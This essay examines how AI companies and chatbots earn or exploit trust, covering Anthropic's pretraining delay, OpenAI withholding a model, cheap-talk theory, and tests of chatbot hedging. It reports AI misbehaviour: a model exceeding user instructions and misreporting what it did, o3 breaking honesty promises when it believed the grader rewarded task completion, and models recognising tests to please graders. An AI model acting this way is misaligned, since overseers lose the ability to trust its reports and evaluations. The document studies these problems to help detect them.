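In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting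 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

The six-week pretraining pause can be seen as a real sacrifice because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei points out, so Anthropic could lose much of a lead in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) mentions another sacrifice, which is that Anthropic is moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

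Another commenter asks whether the delay is "safety-washing", which means making a company look safer than it is. The commenter suggests that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. A third commenter replies that announcing a sham delay would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

The delay may also do little for the public. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Based on its model, the group estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues in the meantime, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait as AI increasingly automates AI research, the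 group expects the wait to postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so their figure isn't independent support.

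These estimates measure the benefit to the public, not the cost to Anthropic. A six-week delay could lose the company customers even if it postponed danger by only two days, so a small benefit doesn't prove that the company gave up nothing. Someone deciding whether to believe Anthropic's safety claims needs to know both the cost and the benefit, because even a large sacrifice may do little good.

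Anthropic also had reasons to want a good reputation. It had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. We can't tell from one day's price why investors bought, but nothing suggests they saw the plan as a serious loss.

Amodei openly acknowledges the role of reputation in his "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and competitors then copy them. On this view, a company can be sincere and still benefit from looking responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less confident in the strategy and considers the standards at Anthropic's "top" far too low. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. He also suspects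 that job candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would give competitors a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to an earlier essay by Amodei, arguing that a company's moral concerns and its self-interest can't be aligned. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market launch.

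OpenAI's decision to withhold a model can also be read both ways. In September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed the decision, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done.

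Cancelling the planned release of a more capable model hurts a company commercially, but releasing one that exceeded its instructions could have hurt OpenAI more, through angry customers and lawsuits. OpenAI therefore didn't need to be unusually principled to withhold it. Announcing that one model failed also suggests that the company's released models passed a meaningful test, which helps its reputation whether or not the test is strict.

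The case also shows that a model and its maker can deserve different levels of trust. The model gave unreliable accounts of its own actions, while the company admitted that it had fallen short. A company could also release a candid model while hiding its own test results.

### What outside evaluators can confirm

A reader can't settle these questions from an announcement, because the company decides what goes into it. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting that even in risk reports of hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly think that a chatbot's statement of purpose should be binding and open to audit, because it depends on what the operator reports.

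In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access employees have. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

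Evaluators with enough access could check much of what is disputed about the delay. Planning documents would show whether Anthropic had intended to start pretraining in November, and computing records would show what its machines did instead. Evaluators could also test whether security had improved by January. At OpenAI, they could examine the results that led the company to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra and check whether it had held earlier models to the same standard.

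Evaluators can't establish whether a company acted from principle or for publicity. The motive matters less once somebody has verified what the company did, because the public gets the same protection either way. A company that cares about its reputation may behave better if it expects evaluators to reveal broken promises.

However, revealing a broken promise may not be enough. Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective because serious government penalties back them up, and the monitoring Amodei described in September had no such backing. Amodei went further in his November essay, proposing a law that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both measures.

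An evaluator's reputation can also lead people to trust a company more than the evaluation justifies. Customers who hear that independent experts work inside an AI developer may assume that the experts have approved everything it does, including how it handles personal data. The evaluators Amodei describes would check the developer's safety practices. The pharmacy is a separate company, and someone would have to inspect its records to find out whether it shares conversations with insurers.

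## Can humility be used to win trust that is not deserved?

Humility can in theory be used to win undeserved trust, because an unreliable source can copy a reliable one's modest statements whenever making them carries no penalty. In experiments, people exploit a record of honesty, and training can lead an AI model to make modest statements that have little relation to its actual errors. There seems to be no documented case of an operator deliberately using a chatbot's humility to make false claims more believable. The argument therefore rests on models of communication, experiments with people, and tests of how AI models express doubt.

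### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a sender knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then acts on it.

Cheap talk can carry information if the two people want similar things. Suppose a salesperson knows how well a supplement works on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, but wants the customer to think it is 0.1 better than it is. The customer can't believe an exact figure, because the salesperson would add 0.1. But the customer can believe a vaguer message about whether the value is above or below 0.3. On hearing "low", the customer would assume 0.15 on average, and on hearing "high", 0.65. If the true value is exactly 0.3, the salesperson wants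 the customer to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 the salesperson prefers to say "low", and above it "high", so lying gains nothing. If the salesperson wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the customer would learn nothing from any message.

A costly signal works even when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. Michael Spence's 1973 example was education. Suppose employers pay graduates $50,000 more over their careers, and the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to a cost of $30,000 for an able worker and $70,000 for a less able one. Only the able worker gains by studying, so the degree identifies able workers even if it teaches them nothing.

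"I could be wrong" is close to pure cheap talk when a chatbot says it, because the operator can add it to any answer for free. An admission that sends a customer to a competitor costs the operator more, just as turning away business costs a human adviser. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model becomes one of costly signalling if the cost of lying rises with the size of the lie. Fines or lost customers could impose such a cost on an operator, but only for lies that somebody might discover.

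### How much an admission is worth

Suppose a customer thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Suppose also that 90% of reliable sources admit when they reach the limits of their knowledge, but only 30% of unreliable ones do. Among 100 sources of each kind, 90 reliable and 30 unreliable ones would admit it, so a source that does has a 75% chance of being reliable (90 out of 120).

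Each admission multiplies the odds by 90/30, or 3. Three independent admissions multiply them by 27, which raises the probability to 96%. The table shows what happens as unreliable sources learn to copy the behaviour.

| Unreliable sources that admit limits | Chance of reliability after one admission | After three independent admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 96% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

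After three admissions, a customer who hasn't noticed the change would still be 96% sure that a source is reliable when the actual chance is only 50%.

The calculation also assumes that the admissions are independent. If one line in a chatbot's instructions produces all three, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 75%. This is a serious problem for judging chatbots because the same training and instructions affect every answer a customer sees.

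### A source that tells the truth until a lie pays

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines how an untrustworthy source could earn trust by being accurate. In the model, a receiver repeatedly gets information from a source who may be a friend or an enemy. The receiver can judge the source only by its actions, so each accurate report makes the source look more like a friend.

An enemy who lies gains once but loses the receiver's trust when the lie is discovered. When little is at stake, the enemy gives up little by telling the truth and keeps the chance to deceive the receiver later. Suppose a successful lie is worth 1 to the enemy on an ordinary question and 20 on an important one that is coming soon. The enemy does better to tell the truth until the important question arrives and then lie, because no later opportunity is worth as much.

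*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested a game of this kind. In each of 20 rounds, a sender told a receiver which of two equally likely states was true. In the main version, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more by misleading the receiver. Receivers learned after each round whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

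About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. They earned an average of 361 points over the five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier. Among receivers who had not yet seen a lie, 57% kept becoming more trusting through the fifth round, while 24% became more cautious in that round.

The receivers knew that human senders lied half the time overall. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that many of them assumed this rate was the same in every round. On that assumption, a human sender would tell the truth four times in a row only 1 time in 16, so four true messages would raise the probability of facing the honest computer from 20% to 80%. But many of the human senders who lied told the truth in the first four rounds and waited until the fifth to lie.

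In another version, receivers knew what human senders stood to gain. The tactic still gave senders an advantage in the first two games, but no clear one after that. So knowing a source's interests may not protect people until they have also seen how the source exploits them.

Reputation can also keep a source honest. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found that leaders in an experimental joint venture sometimes held back potentially profitable advice to protect their credibility with followers. Reputation is a weaker restraint on lies that people are unlikely to discover, such as a false promise not to share conversations with insurers.

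### When experts can afford to say "I don't know"

Even competent experts may hide their ignorance to protect their reputations. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2018) ask what would make them admit it. In their model, some questions have no knowable answer. Competent experts know which questions can be answered and what the answers are, while incompetent experts know neither. In the basic version, both types care only about looking competent.

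For example, suppose half of all experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and each question has two equally likely answers. If every expert were honest, 80 out of 100 would say "I don't know": all 50 incompetent ones and the 30 competent ones with unanswerable questions. A client who hears "I don't know" would therefore put the chance that the expert is competent at 38%.

Now suppose the client later learns the right answer. An expert who guesses correctly looks competent. A wrong guess shows only that the expert didn't know, so the client's estimate stays at 38%. It doesn't fall further, because competent and incompetent experts who don't know the answer have the same incentive to guess. Guessing therefore leads to an average estimate of 69%, so experts stop admitting when they don't know.

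The incentives change if the client also learns whether the question was answerable. The table shows the client's average estimate of how likely the expert is to be competent.

| What the client learns later | Expert who doesn't know the answer | After "I don't know" | After a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Either kind | 38% | 69% |
| The right answer and whether anyone could have known it | Competent | 50% | 0% |
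| The right answer and whether anyone could have known it | Incompetent | 30% | 20% |

A competent expert can now safely say "I don't know", because the client will see that nobody could have known. A guess would suggest that the expert hadn't recognised the question as unanswerable. In this example, incompetent experts also do better by admitting ignorance. But if 80% of questions were answerable, they would do better by guessing, since "I don't know" would usually reveal their incompetence.

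Backus and Little compare this extra check to peer review, in which other experts judge whether a question was feasible. Chatbot users can seldom judge this themselves, but a pharmacist reviewing the pharmacy's chatbot could, and could credit it for declining a question that no reference work answers.

### Three ways to exploit humility

An operator could have its chatbot admit only trivial faults. A pharmacy's chatbot might apologise for misspelling a customer's name, then recommend the pharmacy's own supplement for back pain. Ettinger and Jehiel retell a story from Robert Cialdini about a waiter who used a similar tactic. When the first person at a large table ordered a starter, the waiter would say it wasn't good that evening and suggest a cheaper one. The diners then trusted him when he recommended expensive wines.

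The waiter gave up a little money, so his advice looked like an admission against interest. A chatbot gives up even less when it apologizes for a spelling mistake, and the apology reveals nothing new, since the customer can already see the mistake.

Selective hedging is harder to spot. The chatbot could say "studies differ, and I may be missing something" about ibuprofen, then state without any hedge that the pharmacy's supplement relieves back pain within a week. The hedge about ibuprofen may be accurate. But a customer who has learned to expect the chatbot to hedge when the evidence is uncertain could take the supplement claim as settled, much as readers found headlines without warnings more believable.

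People who would avoid an outright lie may be comfortable with this approach. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which people with a conflict of interest preferred evading the truth to lying, especially when they could tell part of the truth. An employee who would never tell a chatbot to lie about the supplement might still tell it to "focus on the benefits".

A chatbot could also use a modest tone that is unrelated to its errors. For example, it might open a random third of its answers with "I could be wrong, but". That would always be true, because any answer could be wrong. But it wouldn't help customers identify the wrong answers, and any trust they gained from the tone would be unjustified.

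### Deliberate design and accidental habits

A chatbot can mislead people in the same way as the enemy in Sobel's model, but without anyone having planned it. An operator could tell its chatbot to apologise readily and never express doubt about the company's products. But the customer would see the same pattern if the model had learned to hedge about medicines because medical writing is cautious, and to praise products without reservation because advertisements are written that way.

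The right fix depends on the cause. A regulator could forbid operators from instructing chatbots to hide doubts about the operators' products, but that wouldn't change behavior that came from training. To change that, the developer would have to alter the training data or what the training rewards.

### What training rewards

Many tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the main tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher than one that correctly signals when it is unsure.

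Models can learn to guess even when users ask them not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

One proposal is to change how the main tests are scored instead of adding separate tests for false statements. A test could subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the size of the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%, so a model that is less sure does better to say "I don't know".

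Training on users' satisfaction ratings creates a different pressure. It could also teach models to guess, as Nahar and colleagues warn, but it need not discourage a modest tone. In Xu and colleagues' word game, a model that expressed medium uncertainty earned the most trust and satisfaction, whether or not it was accurate. A model under both pressures might learn to answer every question in a pleasantly modest tone. This prediction combines separate findings, and nobody seems to have trained a model to test it.

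A model may also learn what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

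The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often the models broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was usually honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but rarely when it had learned the opposite. If humility works the same way, a model could reliably admit its limits when it expects a grader to reward this, and do so much less often otherwise.

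The experiment tested promises in coding tasks, not hedges in conversations with customers, and safety training might have changed the result. The experiment shows that training can make a model's honest behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the chatbots people use.

### Do hedges match a model's internal confidence?

If training rewards a modest manner for its own sake, a model's hedges may have little to do with how confident it is. Researchers can't measure that confidence directly, so they estimate it, for example by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Other methods use patterns in the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to words.

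Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used repeated answers to study 13 models on 11 datasets. They allowed that models might use words differently from people. For example, a model could say "perhaps" when it was very confident, and the word would still be informative if the model always used it that way.

Most models used hedges less consistently. Liu and Cohan calculated GPT-5's average confidence when it used each hedge on one dataset, then used those averages to predict its confidence on other questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. A user who learned how confident GPT-5 is when it says "probably" in one subject could therefore misread the word in another.

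Whether a model hedged was more informative about its confidence than which words it used. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by the confidence behind them and compared the rankings across datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.86 when the ranking included sentences with no hedge and 0.39 when it didn't.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including several trained to reason this way, on five datasets. They found that reasoning training alone did not make the models' wording match their internal confidence better.

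A small DeepSeek model got 76% of legal questions right but only 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Yet the confidence expressed in its reasoning was about the same on both, at 0.67 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of Gani and colleagues' three estimates of its internal confidence were slightly higher for the exam than for the legal questions, while the third, based on repeated sampling, was lower.

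This disagreement makes it hard to say whether the model was hiding doubt or had none to express. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call errors in which a model is genuinely confident "honest mistakes". They argue that developers can fix these errors only by giving models more knowledge, but can train models to express the doubt they do have. According to Yona and colleagues, leading models score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a measure of how well hedges match confidence, where 0.5 means no relationship.

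### Can calibrated humility mislead?

One objection is that calibrated humility can't mislead anyone, because a customer who believes a well-calibrated chatbot trusts it exactly as much as they should. On this view, only badly calibrated humility is dangerous, and better calibration would remove the danger.

The objection is right about the stated confidence of a typical answer, but calibration is only measured on average. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that states the same confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

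Averages can also hide a bias in the operator's favour. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot claims 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, 900 about general medicine and 100 about the pharmacy's own products. It gets 828 of the medical answers right (92%) and 72 of the product answers right (72%). That makes 900 right answers in total, so the chatbot is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is badly overconfident about the products the pharmacy wants to sell.

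A tester could find this bias by scoring the two groups separately, but only if the right answers were available, and for many important claims they aren't. Customers and outside testers can't look up whether the pharmacy keeps its promise about insurers, or whether the supplement will still seem safe in ten years. A system that is well calibrated on questions people can check may therefore still be dishonest about the rest.

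Because the same model answers both kinds of question, its honesty about medicines is at least some evidence of its honesty about privacy, if the same process produces all its hedges and doesn't depend on whether people are likely to check a claim. But an operator can give a chatbot special instructions about the company's products and policies, so good calibration on medicines may come from the developer's work while the claims about privacy come from the pharmacy. Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's honesty can depend on what it expects a grader to reward.

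### Tests an outsider can run

An outsider can start by testing whether a chatbot's hedges predict its errors. The tester asks it realistic questions with known answers and counts how often it is wrong with and without a hedge. If the two error rates are about the same, the hedges are not informative.

Duan and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, using the probabilities that people attach to each phrase. The models' wording predicted errors better than chance in 7 of 8 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where its wording did worse than chance. Good results in one subject may not carry over to another, so testers need to use the kinds of question that customers ask.

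Asking the same question again can test whether a hedge is sincere. Yona and colleagues argue that "I am uncertain" should mean the model is likely to give a conflicting answer next time. A tester could ask each question ten times in separate conversations. If the chatbot gives the same answer every time but still says it is unsure, the hedge may be only a habit. Gani and colleagues found that this way of estimating uncertainty disagrees with others, so a mismatch is worth investigating but doesn't prove the hedge is insincere.

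Backus and Little's model suggests including questions that nobody could answer, such as whether a particular customer will get a headache next Tuesday. A chatbot that recognises its limits should decline these but answer similar questions that have known answers. Declining both kinds equally often would suggest general caution.

The questions shouldn't look like a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preferences openly, some models recognised the test and sided with users because they expected graders to reward that choice. The developer, or an evaluator working inside the company, could get around this by retraining the model on invented documents. Outsiders usually can't do that with a commercial model, but they can at least write questions the way customers do and spread them over many conversations.

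The most direct test of exploitation is whether the chatbot hedges less when the operator's interests are at stake. If the pharmacy sells its own ibuprofen beside another brand with the same dose and ingredients, a tester could ask identical questions about the safety and effectiveness of each. The same evidence applies to both, so the chatbot should hedge equally often. With about 290 questions for each brand, the tester would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop in hedging from 30% of answers to 20%.

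If the products aren't identical, the tester must also check accuracy, because the pharmacy may have given the chatbot detailed information about its own products, which would justify greater confidence. Fewer hedges about those products are suspicious if the chatbot makes just as many mistakes about them as about other products.

A tester could then ask the underlying model the same questions without the pharmacy's instructions, if the developer sells access to it. If the model hedges equally about both brands on its own but favours the pharmacy's brand on the pharmacy's website, the pharmacy's instructions or documents are the likely cause. If it favours the same brand in both places, its training is the more likely cause.
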